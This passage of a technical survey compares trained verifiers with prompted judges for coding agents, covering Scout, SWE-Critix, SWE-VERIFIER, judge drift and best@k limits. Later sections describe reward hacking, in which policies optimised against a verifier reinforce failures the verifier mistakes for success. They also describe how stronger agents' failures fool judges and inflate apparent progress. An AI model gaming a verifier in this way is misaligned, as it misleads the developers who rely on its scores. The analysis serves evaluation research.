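Some criteria in the published rubrics are redundant or too specific. Two criteria in the matplotlib rubric require the patch to set the same attribute before the same call, so a correct patch that works differently would lose points twice. In another rubric, one criterion requires a change to a particular file, while another allows the fix in either of two places. Even the original human fixes average only 0.82 under Sonnet's rubrics. The lost points matter little for selection if every attempt loses the same ones, but a fixed pass mark would reject some good patches.

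### Training a model to write rubrics

Agentic Rubrics did train a patch classifier in a separate experiment. It fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-32B on 4,696 patches with test labels to answer YES or NO, and a second copy on 2,000 examples of Sonnet's work to write rubrics. The rubric writer led to substantially better selection than the classifier.

That does not settle whether training a rubric writer is better than training a classifier. Shum and colleagues found verifiers unreliable when trained on fewer than roughly 5,000 examples, and the classifier had fewer than that. It also saw only patches and had to judge them itself, whereas GPT-5 presumably did the grading for the rubric writer.

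## Scout, SWE-Critix and SWE-VERIFIER: trained verifiers against prompted judges

Three studies from autumn 2026 trained verifiers for coding and command-line agents. Scout and SWE-VERIFIER beat prompted judges in most of their tests, but the margins were small and some of the judges were weak. SWE-Critix improved greatly with training, but its developers have not yet compared it with a strong prompted judge.

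### What a fair comparison needs

A trained verifier can beat a prompted judge, or lose to one, for reasons that have nothing to do with training. A fair comparison has to meet several conditions:

- *The same trajectories.* In Kwok and colleagues' April announcement and their July paper, LLM-as-a-Verifier reached almost the same score on Terminal-Bench, but the April gain was larger because the agent solved fewer tasks in a single attempt.
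- *The same input.* A judge that sees only the patch, or only the last screenshot, has less to work with than a verifier that reads the whole trajectory.
- *A well-designed prompt.* The Universal Verifier agreed with people better than older judges did when they ran on the same models.
- *Tasks that are new to the trained verifier.* Otherwise it may have learned what a correct solution to each task looks like.
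- *Enough tasks.* Two verifiers can only get different results on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail, which is often a small part of a benchmark.
- *All the costs.* These include the extra attempts, every reading of a trajectory, and the training.

Small benchmarks make it especially hard to tell whether one verifier is better than another. Suppose verifier A solves five more tasks than verifier B. If their results differ on only five tasks and A wins all of them, two equally good verifiers would show a gap this large about 6% of the time. If their results differ on 15 tasks, with A winning ten and B winning five, two equally good verifiers would show a gap this large about 30% of the time.

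### How Scout learns to judge steps

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model that labels every step of a trajectory correct or incorrect. A step counts as incorrect if it does more than read information, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and leads away from a solution. The labels for coding and command-line runs come from existing collections of agent records, which the researchers checked and standardised. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. They agreed well on whether there was one (a Cohen's κ of 0.77) and on which step it was (0.73).

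Training has three stages:

1. *Written analyses.* Gemini 3 Flash receives a trajectory with the correct labels and explains the label of each step. If its verdicts don't match the labels exactly, it tries again.
2. *Imitation.* Scout, which starts as Qwen3-4B, learns to produce these analyses from the trajectory alone. The training set has 1,904 trajectories.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* Scout writes four analyses of each trajectory and earns a reward for verdicts that match the labels.

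The reward has to discourage an easy shortcut. About 91% of the steps in the data are correct, so a model that approves everything is usually right. For a trajectory that contains mistakes, the reward is

r = 0.7 × (share of correct steps approved × share of incorrect steps caught) + 0.3 × (1 if the model finds any mistake, otherwise 0).

In a run with 18 correct steps and 2 incorrect ones, approving every step earns nothing, because the share of incorrect steps caught is zero. If Scout catches one mistake and wrongly flags three correct steps, it earns 0.7 × (15/18 × 1/2) + 0.3 = 0.59. Averaging the two shares instead of multiplying them would give 0.50 for approving every step, not far below the 0.67 for the more useful analysis. The second term, 0.3 in this example, gives Scout something to learn from before it can find the right steps. For a trajectory without mistakes, Scout gets the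 full reward only if it approves every step.

Rahman and colleagues also prompted six general models to find the first mistake. The best named the exact step in 27% of the flawed coding runs and 32% of the flawed command-line runs. Scout did better on a held-out set, which makes it more useful for debugging. Some of its advantage may come from learning how these annotators apply their definition.

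Finding mistakes is a different task from predicting success, though. Of the 2,518 runs analysed, 343 solved the task despite a labelled mistake, and 588 failed without a single decisive mistake. A verifier that reproduced the labels perfectly and accepted only runs without a mistake would therefore mispredict the outcome of 37% of runs. On the command-line tasks, it would accept 43% of the failed runs.

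### Selecting attempts with Scout

Scout nevertheless had the best results when Rahman and colleagues used it to choose among finished attempts. They took their candidates from Kwok and colleagues' earlier work, with five attempts at each of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and three at nearly all of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The table adds the result that Kwok and colleagues announced in April, apparently for the same Terminal-Bench attempts:

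| Selection method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (one attempt by Claude Opus 4.6) | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 86.4% | |
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

All the verifiers chose from the same attempts, so the comparison meets the first condition. It does less well on the others.

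The Gemini judges could probably have done better with a different setup. On Terminal-Bench, the attempts Gemini 3.0 Flash chose scored slightly worse than a single attempt, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.6 points with LLM-as-a-Verifier's prompt and scoring. Rahman and colleagues rank Scout's candidates by the probability of a "yes" verdict, but they don't explain how the Gemini judges ranked theirs. If those judges gave only a verdict or a step number, many attempts would have tied. Scout's lead on Terminal-Bench falls from 5.9 points to 3.8 when it is compared with LLM-as-a-Verifier, the strongest prompted method in the table.

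That lead is only three or four tasks. Even if Scout won every task on which the two methods differed, chance alone could produce such a result at least one time in eight. The lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, about five tasks, is also inconclusive. The exact number is unclear because 90.2% of 89 tasks is not a whole number. The percentage may be an average over several scoring runs.

On SWE-bench Verified, Scout solved three more tasks than Gemini 3.0 Flash and 11 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pro solved three more tasks than Flash on the other benchmark but eight fewer on this one, so differences of a few tasks are weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

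The SWE-bench attempts also come from three models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, is a better baseline than Claude Opus 4.6 because it solves 76.8% of tasks in the same scaffold, according to Kwok and colleagues, compared with 75.6%. Scout's gain over always submitting the Opus 4.5 attempt would be 1.2 points, or six tasks.

Scout's training data may overlap with the test tasks, which is a more serious concern. The labelled data included 1,851 Terminal-Bench runs before the researchers set some aside. If these cover the same 89 tasks, that is about 20 runs per task. The researchers kept training trajectories out of the test for finding mistakes, but they describe no such separation for the selection test. Familiarity with the tasks could help explain why Scout selects so well even though its training labels predict success only loosely.

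BixBench, a set of biological data-analysis tasks, avoids this problem because Scout was not trained on any of them. Selection with Scout raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%, a much smaller gain than on Terminal-Bench, even though it had 16 attempts per task to choose from.

### SWE-Critix: learning from pairs

SWE-Critix has a much larger test set, so chance has little effect on its results. Hu and Chong started with CoderForge-Preview, which contains 258,000 trajectories that Qwen3-Coder-480B generated on 51,000 issues in the OpenHands scaffold. They removed trajectories that were longer than 64,000 tokens or had no patch, then set aside a fifth of the issues for testing.

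For the first stage of training, GPT-5.5 read one successful and one failed attempt at the same issue. It described each agent's actions and mistakes, and why the agent succeeded or failed. Seeing both attempts makes the decisive difference easier to find. Hu and Chong then rewrote the analyses so that each covers a single trajectory, because the verifier will not have a second attempt to compare. Some reasons may only be apparent from the other attempt, in which case the verifier learns to state conclusions it cannot derive from its input.

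The base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, first learned to imitate 10,390 of these analyses. In the second stage, it wrote its own analyses of about 109,000 other trajectories and received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the test results and −1 if it didn't, regardless of whether its reasoning was sound.

Accuracy rose from 57% for the base model to 66% after imitation and 78% after reinforcement learning. Always answering "yes" would also score 66%, because 66% of the test trajectories are successes. The base model scored lower than that because about one in seven of its responses contained no usable verdict and counted as an error. Only 68 of its more than 37,000 usable verdicts were "no". Much of the 21-point rise therefore comes from learning to answer in the required format, and the final accuracy is 12 points higher than always answering "yes" would achieve.

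The results vary a lot with the source of the tasks:

| Source | Always "yes" | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2E-Gym | 68% | 52% | 62% | 67% | 48% |
| SWE-rebench | 65% | 71% | 78% | 79% | 23% |
| SWE-smith | 66% | 66% | 82% | 92% | 39% |
| All | 66% | 66% | 78% | 85% | 36% |

The last two columns describe the final model. On the R2E-Gym tasks, its accuracy is six points lower than if it always answered "yes". It can still weakly distinguish successes from failures, since it accepts 67% of the successes and 48% of the failures, but most of the trajectories it rejects are successes. Hu and Chong suggest that R2E-Gym supplied too little training data. R2E-Gym's labels may also be worse, because language models wrote its issues and some of its tests.

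These results show that training turned a model with almost no ability to judge trajectories into a moderately good verifier. Hu and Chong leave the comparison with a strong prompted judge for future work. GPT-5.5 would be an obvious choice of judge, since it wrote the analyses. Running it on all 43,445 test trajectories would be expensive, but a random 1,000 would measure its accuracy to within about three points. Testing both verifiers on several attempts at the same issue would also show which one picks better attempts, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

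### SWE-VERIFIER: checking a few actions

Unlike the other two studies, *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compares trained and untrained versions of the same small model in the same role. Its verifier, built on Qwen3.5-4B, scores each action before the agent takes it. If the score is below a threshold, the system switches to one-step lookahead and chooses among several proposed actions. Nebius used one-step lookahead at every step.

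To make the training data, the researchers collected 500 successful trajectories from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, they asked weaker and stronger models for alternative actions, removed near-duplicates and ran the rest. GPT-5.6 then wrote criteria for the step and scored each action with access to the results. The small model trained on about 30,000 scored actions from 6,000 steps, learning to predict the scores without seeing the results.

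In one published example, the teacher's choice of action changed with its prompt. The agent was fixing a function in cookiecutter, a tool for project templates, that misidentified two repository addresses. It had already confirmed the error by running the function on both. The possible next actions included two flawed patches and a repeat of the same check. With a basic prompt, the teacher chose the first patch. When it could also see the result of each action, it chose the second. When it also had to write a checklist, it chose to repeat the check. Zou and colleagues count this as the right decision because one patch left an existing fault in place and the other would have caused a new error. But the teacher's summary suggested that the function might already be working, although the agent's output had shown the opposite. The teacher gave the redundant check a score of 0.84, and labels like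 this could teach a verifier to favor cautious actions over ones that make progress.

Two policies attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Costs are relative to one ordinary attempt:

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No verifier | 75.47 ± 1.40% | 1.00 | 72.60 ± 0.53% | 1.00 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, 3 attempts | 75.85 ± 0.87% | 3.50 | 74.30 ± 0.58% | 4.19 |
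| Policy checks its own actions, every step | 75.27 ± 1.86% | 3.35 | 72.67 ± 0.90% | 3.99 |
| Untrained 4B model, every step | 76.40 ± 0.69% | 2.26 | 72.53 ± 0.70% | 2.03 |
| Untrained 4B model, selected steps | 76.93 ± 1.21% | 1.20 | 73.60 ± 0.35% | 1.17 |
| Trained 4B model, selected steps | 77.20 ± 0.87% | 1.09 | 74.27 ± 1.01% | 1.13 |
| Perfect selector, 3 attempts | 82.20% | 3.00 | 80.60% | 3.00 |

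The trained verifier's gain is 1.7 points with both MiniMax and DeepSeek. The ± figures appear to be standard deviations over about three runs, which would make the standard error of the gain about 1.0 points for MiniMax and 0.7 for DeepSeek. Neither result is decisive alone, but together they make a real improvement likely. The DeepSeek result is cleaner because Zou and colleagues chose the thresholds for MiniMax using 202 of the test tasks, then applied a single fixed threshold to DeepSeek.

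The effect of training is much less certain. The trained model solved about one more task than the untrained one with MiniMax and about three more with DeepSeek, and both differences are well within the noise. It did intervene less often, on 3% to 4% of steps instead of 8% to 13%, which reduced the cost.

Training seems to help the model decide when to intervene more than which action to choose. On the 202 tasks, a simpler trained version solved the most, 72.3%, when it intervened on only 0.5% of steps. When it chose the action at every step, it solved 67.2%, slightly below the 68.5% solved with no verifier. The training data excluded near-duplicate actions, but the alternatives from a single policy are often very similar. SWE-Gym's first verifiers had a related problem, since some of their failures were too easy to recognise.

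Checking actions only when the agent is about to finish might work just as well. In an earlier test, the MiniMax policy judged its own actions under this rule and solved 76.6% of tasks in a single run, at 1.29 times the ordinary cost, while checking 4% of steps. Its solve rate was 0.6 points below the trained verifier's, too small a difference to tell them apart. The cost excludes the separate model that detected when the agent was about to finish.

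The rerun of LLM-as-a-Verifier is not a full test of that method either. In the rerun, the policy judged its own attempts, whereas Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge attempts that, on this benchmark, came from three different models. With MiniMax, the gain of 0.4 points is indistinguishable from zero, although a perfect selector would have gained 6.7. With DeepSeek, the gain of 1.7 points equals the trained verifier's.

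### Accuracy and cost

None of the three studies establishes that a trained verifier is more accurate than a well-designed prompted judge. Scout scores highest on Terminal-Bench, but only by a few tasks, and its training data may have helped. SWE-VERIFIER and LLM-as-a-Verifier tie with each other on one of two policies.

Scout's advantage in compute is clearer, at least for running the verifier. With five attempts and 24 calls per pair, the judge in LLM-as-a-Verifier reads full trajectories 240 times in the first round alone. Scout needs as few as five readings and probably uses a much smaller model.

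How much money this saves depends on what the verifier does. When it picks among finished attempts, most of the cost comes from generating them. In the MiniMax rerun, three attempts cost 3.0 units and judging them cost 0.5, so even a free verifier would have reduced the total by only 14%. A cheap verifier saves more when it checks every action. With MiniMax, checking actions with the untrained 4B model instead of the policy reduced the total cost from 3.35 to 2.26.

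That saving comes from the model's size, since the 4B model was untrained. Training is worthwhile only if it makes a small model accurate enough to replace a large one, or lets it intervene less often. Zou and colleagues also leave the small model's computation out of the cost. The model scores an action at every step, about 46 times per task, and their best version calls it twice for each score. This added cost may be negligible if the policy is expensive to run, but less so if it is cheap.

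Training a verifier can take a lot of compute. Hu and Chong used 128 of Huawei's AI processors for 15 hours of imitation learning and 533 hours of reinforcement learning, or about 70,000 processor-hours. That may be worthwhile for millions of judgments, but a team with a few thousand trajectories to check would probably do better with a prompted judge.

These benchmarks have too few tasks for a decisive test of accuracy. Suppose two verifiers get different results on 10% of tasks, and the better one wins 65% of those, for a lead of three percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the 5% significance level, a test would need about 850 tasks, nearly ten times as many as Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains.

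## How verifiers fare on new agents, scaffolds and repositories

A verifier's published results describe the agents and tasks in one study, but its users soon switch to a newer policy, change the scaffold or work on their own code. Prompted judges tend to accept more of an agent's failures as agents improve, which can make a new version look better than it is. Verifiers trained on enough data can help unfamiliar agents, but there is almost no evidence that training on benchmarks prepares verifiers for real use.

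### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Tests of this change | Tests that only seem to cover it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | SWE-RM with OpenHands-LM-32B; the Nebius critic with GPT-4o; WebJudge-7B with three unseen agents | SWE-RM with the two Qwen3-Coder models, which also supplied training data; SWE-Critix, which used one model's trajectories throughout |
| Scaffold | Nebius's reasoning critics and DeepSWE's reading model, though the policy changed too | SWE-RM, which saw OpenHands trajectories in both training and testing |
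| Repositories or websites | SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, with training projects from outside SWE-bench; Web-Shepherd on unfamiliar kinds of website | SWE-Critix and *Steer, Don't Solve*, which held out issues but not repositories |
| Benchmark to real use | The OpenHands critic trained only on SWE-Gym | Any test on SWE-bench, where the issues are real but no user takes part |

Testing a verifier on held-out issues from the repositories it was trained on doesn't show how well it will work on new repositories. A verifier trained on SymPy issues can learn how that project organises its code and what its tests usually check, which helps with other SymPy issues but not with a company's private codebase. SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym avoided this problem by testing on repositories that were not in the training data. Their results show that verifiers can work on new projects, but not how much accuracy they lose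 there, because neither compared familiar repositories with unfamiliar ones.

The evidence is thinnest for new scaffolds. None of the trained verifiers in the table was tested on a new scaffold with the policy held fixed, so a poor result could come from either the new scaffold or the new policy.

### One judge and 35 coding agents

Prompted judges are not trained on labelled trajectories, but their accuracy also depends on the agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, from September 2026, used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. All ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, mostly with different models, and each solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the study's 250 issues. Three judges read each issue and patch, but not the trajectory, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through because of an outage, so the main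 results exclude it.

| Judge | Successes rejected, median agent | Failures accepted, median agent | Failures accepted, range across agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.6% | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.1% | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22.2% | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% |

Some of this range is due to chance, because the best agents have few failures, and some to agents failing on different tasks. To remove the second effect, the study compared failed patches for the same issue. The judges still accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful patches, but this increase was smaller, so the judges were worse at telling good patches from bad ones when the agents were stronger.

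In a follow-up with eight OpenHands submissions, agents with higher success rates again tended to have higher same-issue false positive rates. The rank correlation averaged 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the original 35 submissions. The trend is therefore not limited to one scaffold, although the follow-up reused the same 250 issues.

This is probably because a strong agent's failures look more like successes. Alternatively, more of those failures may be correct patches that overly strict tests rejected. The study tested this second explanation by having GPT-5.5 review a sample of patches alongside the accepted fix and the tests. GPT-5.5 disputed the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. Wrong labels therefore probably don't explain the trend, though no person has checked GPT-5.5's reviews.

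The study also tested whether an agent's own account of its work misleads judges. Adding the closing message to the patch for 21 of the agents changed the judges' false positive rates by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The concern raised in R2E-Gym about confident comments may apply less to these newer judges, although a closing message is only a small part of a trajectory.

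On web tasks, judges accepted failures more often when other agents had solved the same task, perhaps because those failures were near misses. The prediction that SWE-bench would show the same pattern was wrong. There, failures on widely solved issues were 38 to 48 points less likely to pass the judge than failures on issues no other agent solved. Over-strict tests may partly explain this, since they are common among tasks that no agent solves.

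### How a better-looking failure becomes progress

Suppose an old and a new version of an agent each solve 60 of 100 tasks. The judge accepts 90% of each version's successes. But the new version writes more convincing patches when it fails, so the judge's false positive rate rises from 40% to 55%.

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | 60 | 60 |
| Successes accepted | 54 | 54 |
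| Failures accepted | 16 | 22 |
| Judged success rate | 70% | 76% |

The judge reports six points of progress, and there has been none.

A judge whose error rates stay fixed makes the opposite mistake. If the new version had solved 70 tasks and the false positive rate had stayed at 40%, the judged rate would have risen to only 75%, half of the real improvement. Both effects appear in one formula. Let p be the new version's true success rate and J the judge's recall minus its false positive rate on the old version. Then

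judged change = J × true change + (change in recall) × p + (change in false positive rate) × (1 − p).

In the table, J is 0.5 and the true change is zero, so only the last term remains: 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tested three judges on 20 pairs of successive agent versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for a total of 60 comparisons. Changes in the judges' error rates between versions added an average of 6.8 points to the apparent improvement, but shrinkage offset part of this, leaving a net overstatement of 2.8 points. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to a newer scaffold and a higher effort setting. Its success rate on the tests fell by 0.4 points, but appeared to rise by 8.0 points when judged by GPT-5 mini and by 9.6 points when judged by GPT-6 Sol.

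These errors did less practical harm than the averages suggest. The judges still ranked the 35 agents roughly correctly. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge's scores showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests did not confirm, and in three they failed to show one that the tests did find. Simulated judges with constant error rates disagreed with the tests more often, in about a third of comparisons, presumably because constant errors shrink the measured differences between agents and so hid more of the real improvements. The rising false positive rate usually exaggerates real progress, and the risk of being misled is greatest when two versions perform similarly.

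### Correcting the judge can make things worse

A developer who has labels for the old version might try to correct the judged success rate with the standard method, which subtracts the old false positive rate and divides by J. For the new version in the example, this gives (0.76 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 72%. The correction doubles the false gain from 6 points to 12 because it also divides the error by J.

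On the real version pairs, the correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of this increase would occur even if the judges' error rates were constant, because dividing by a small J also magnifies chance variation. But in simulations of judges with constant error rates, the error rose by a factor of only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 on the real pairs.

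The correction also failed on the study's other two datasets. On one of them, AgentRewardBench, it raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. On average, the evaluators there accepted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures 5.0 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and Llama 3.3's failures 6.7 points less often.

τ-bench tests customer-service agents on airline and retail requests and scores them by the final state of a database. On retail requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%. Three of the four judges also rated Claude higher but overestimated its lead. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points.

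GPT-6 Sol seems to have applied a different standard from the database score. The written policy forbids agents from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, compared with 0.5 times for GPT-4o. The database score ignores the rule, but nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's explanations for rejecting Claude's successes cited it. A developer who cares about the policy might prefer GPT-6 Sol's verdict. A judge's apparent error rate can therefore change when an agent's habits change, even if the judge is applying its instructions correctly.

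The study recommends labelling a random sample of the same tasks for both versions, then using the judge's verdicts only to make the estimate more precise. This keeps the estimate unbiased however the judge's errors change, but with 80 labelled SWE-bench tasks, the verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only about 5%.

### Advice from a critic trained on another agent

A trained critic also has to work with agents that were not in its training data. *Steer, Don't Solve*, from June 2026, tested this with critics that check the trajectory every five or ten steps for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misreading the problem, and add a sentence or two of guidance to the agent's context. The critics learned to do this from examples written by Claude Opus 4.6.

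The most direct test varied whose trajectories the critic learned from. These are the success rates on SWE-bench Verified with an 8-billion-parameter critic:

| Agent in the training data | Qwen3-Next-80B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No critic | 20.0% | 8.8% |
| CWM-32B | 23.6% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 26.2% | 10.6% |
| Both | 25.2% | 13.8% |

The critic trained only on CWM-32B's trajectories improved the results of two other agents by 3.6 and 2.6 points. Critics still seem to work better on agents whose trajectories they were trained on. Qwen3-Next gained more from a critic trained on its own trajectories, even though that critic had fewer than half as many training examples as the CWM-32B one.

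The larger gains in the main results, from 5.6 to 16.0 points across six agents, come partly from agents submitting a patch before they run out of steps. Without a critic, GLM-4.7-Flash, which gained the most, submitted a patch in only 36% of its runs. An untrained 4-billion-parameter critic raised that share to 70% and raised the success rate by 8.2 points, about half of the best trained critic's gain. This may be because the critic is instructed to recommend submitting when steps are running out. Training mattered more for GPT-OSS-120B, whose success rate fell by 3.6 points with the untrained critic and rose by 14.4 with the best trained one.

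The evidence on new repositories is weaker. The Hugging Face documentation for *Qwen3-8B-Critic-SFT* lists 500 training issues from matplotlib, Moto and SymPy. About a fifth of SWE-bench Verified's tasks also come from matplotlib and SymPy. Separate results for the benchmark's ten other projects would show whether the overlap helped. On 300 tasks in other programming languages, the critic raised the success rates of two agents by 2.0 points each, or six tasks. This is encouraging, but six tasks are too few to settle how well the critic handles new repositories. All the experiments used the same scaffold.

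### Why one benchmark-trained critic failed and another worked

The OpenHands study and SWE-RM seem to contradict each other. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the OpenHands study, concludes that critics trained on benchmarks do not transfer to real use. Its critic trained only on SWE-Gym did slightly worse than chance on real work and also selected worse than chance on SWE-bench. Yet SWE-RM, which learned entirely from test-labelled trajectories, improved selection for all three agents in its study.

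Shum and colleagues tested SWE-RM only on benchmarks, so the studies disagree about SWE-bench but not about real use. The most likely reason is training size. SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 trajectories and the failed critic on 4,238. In SWE-RM's ablations, extra attempts could make selection worse when the training set was that small. The same seems to have happened with the failed critic. On tasks with mixed outcomes, its picks solved 49.2% when it chose between two attempts and 45.6% when it chose among eight.

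Context length cannot be the main cause, because all the critics Wang and colleagues trained had the same 64,000-token window, and several of them selected far better than chance.

The mix of policies in the training data probably matters, but less than the amount of data. SWE-RM was not trained on OpenHands-LM-32B's trajectories, yet it raised that agent's success rate by 11.6 points. The strength of the agent may matter more. SWE-Gym's verifier, which had even less training data than the failed OpenHands critic, helped OpenHands-LM-32B but not the stronger Qwen3-Coder models. The OpenHands critic was used on even stronger agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If failures become harder to recognise as agents improve, weak verifiers will stop being useful before strong ones do.

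Adding real-world data to the OpenHands training set brought in about 150,000 segments, making the set much larger as well as more realistic. Either change could have caused the improvement on SWE-bench, which leaves a gap in the OpenHands argument. The number of outcome labels is not the only factor, though, because without the behavioural features, adding 4,266 survival labels improved selection more than adding 8,203 merge labels did.

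Training the same critic on 150,000 benchmark trajectories would separate the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of its realism. It would be simpler to run SWE-RM on the real-world test segments and see whether a large verifier trained on benchmarks can predict what developers keep. Until someone does this, the failure on real use has been shown only for one small critic trained on little data.

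### Training a policy against a verifier

A verifier may happen to score a new agent's failures as successes, but training a policy with that score as its reward reinforces such failures. Early in training, the policy can usually still improve at the task in many ways, so the score and the true success rate rise together. As those improvements run out, a growing share of each increase in score comes from the verifier's errors.

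*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* cites two earlier findings of this kind. Gao and colleagues (2023) showed that optimising against a fixed reward model eventually lowers the true reward while the reward model's score keeps rising. Wen and colleagues (2025) showed that the problem also affects human judges, who can accept more wrong answers from a model after it is trained on human feedback.

For a verifier of agent trajectories, this means that the false positive rate rises on the policy's current failures and the AUC falls on its current attempts, even though the verifier's weights have not changed. Rescoring an old labelled test set would not reveal the problem, because a fixed verifier gives the same trajectories the same scores. Developers need new labels for the policy's latest attempts. They can then add the attempts the verifier misjudged to its training data, much as Nebius proposed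 for the failures its search uncovered.

It is unclear how quickly coding verifiers lose accuracy in this way. When Shum and colleagues used SWE-RM as the only reward, its early lead faded. A gradual loss of accuracy could explain this, but so could errors that SWE-RM made from the start. Comparing its AUC on the policy's attempts from before and after training would distinguish the two explanations.

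## How much of a perfect selector's gain verifiers capture

Extra attempts give an agent more chances to solve a task, so pass@k cannot fall as k grows. However, best@k also depends on the verifier finding a correct attempt, and extra attempts include more wrong ones that it may accept. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from mathematics in which a small Llama model, given thousands of attempts, answered 98% of the problems correctly at least once, but submitting its most common answer solved only about 43%.

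### The limit for a verifier that accepts or rejects

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and a verifier accepts successes at rate t and failures at rate f. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. If the system submits a randomly chosen accepted attempt, the chance that it is correct is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

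This formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but they don't change the proportion of accepted attempts that are correct.

For a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the limit on a task with p = 0.3 is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%. On a task with p = 0.05, it is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19), or 19%, because there are 19 wrong attempts for every correct one. The table shows how quickly best@k approaches these limits if the system submits a random attempt whenever the verifier rejects every attempt.

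| Attempts | pass@k, p = 0.3 | best@k, p = 0.3 | pass@k, p = 0.05 | best@k, p = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 10% | 8% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 19% | 13% |
| 8 | 94% | 65% | 34% | 17% |
| 16 | 100% | 66% | 56% | 19% |
| 64 | 100% | 66% | 96% | 19% |

Only a better verifier can raise the limit. When the verifier accepts an attempt, the odds that the attempt is correct are multiplied by t/f, where t is the share of correct attempts it accepts and f is the share of failures it accepts. That ratio is 4.5 here. For 90% of accepted attempts on the harder task to be correct, it would have to be 171, so the verifier could accept only about 0.5% of failures.

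The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent and that p, t and f are the same for every attempt. In practice, a policy may make the same mistake repeatedly, and a verifier that accepts it once will probably accept it again.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so using a benchmark's average p gives the wrong limit. If p is 0.05 on half the tasks and 0.55 on the other half, the average p of 0.3 gives a limit of 66%, but the average of the tasks' limits is 52%.

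### Tests of the limit

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on short Python problems, using each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which solutions were correct. For several weaker models, solutions that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not match GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

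Stroebl and colleagues also used a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B's results in which 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87) and 42% are hard (p = 0.13). The verifier accepts every correct solution (t = 1) and a quarter of wrong ones (f = 0.25). With unlimited attempts, accuracy is 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. Later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, since a single rejection raises the chance that a task is hard from 42% to 83%. If a wrong submission loses as much value as a correct one gains, further attempts at a hard task lose value on average. When the loss was four times the gain, the best number of attempts in their experiments was five or fewer for all four models.

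In that study, the "false positive rate" is the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, which is lower for stronger models. Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept, and found that it rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible. For example, if Vicuna-7B solved 10% of tasks and GPT-4o solved 90%, about 12% of Vicuna-7B's accepted solutions would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

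Iyengar also tested the formula on coding agents, using 22 attempts by R2E-Gym's agent at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified issues. Estimates from two to six attempts per issue predicted the success rate for up to 16 attempts. The average error was 2.7 points when t and f could differ between issues, and 5.4 points when they had to be the same for every issue.

The best acceptance threshold depended on the number of attempts. With a single attempt, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had nothing else to submit. A stricter threshold helped with four or more attempts.

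A simulation in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows the same limit on 1,319 mathematics problems. With f = 0.08 and t = 0.85, the share of problems solved was 94.4% with an average budget of either two or three attempts per problem.

### What a graded score changes

If the system submits the attempt with the highest score, the result depends more and more on the very top of the scale as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a verifier's scores fall into three bands:

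| Score | Share of successes | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10% | 80% |
| High | 88% | 15% |
| Highest | 2% | 5% |

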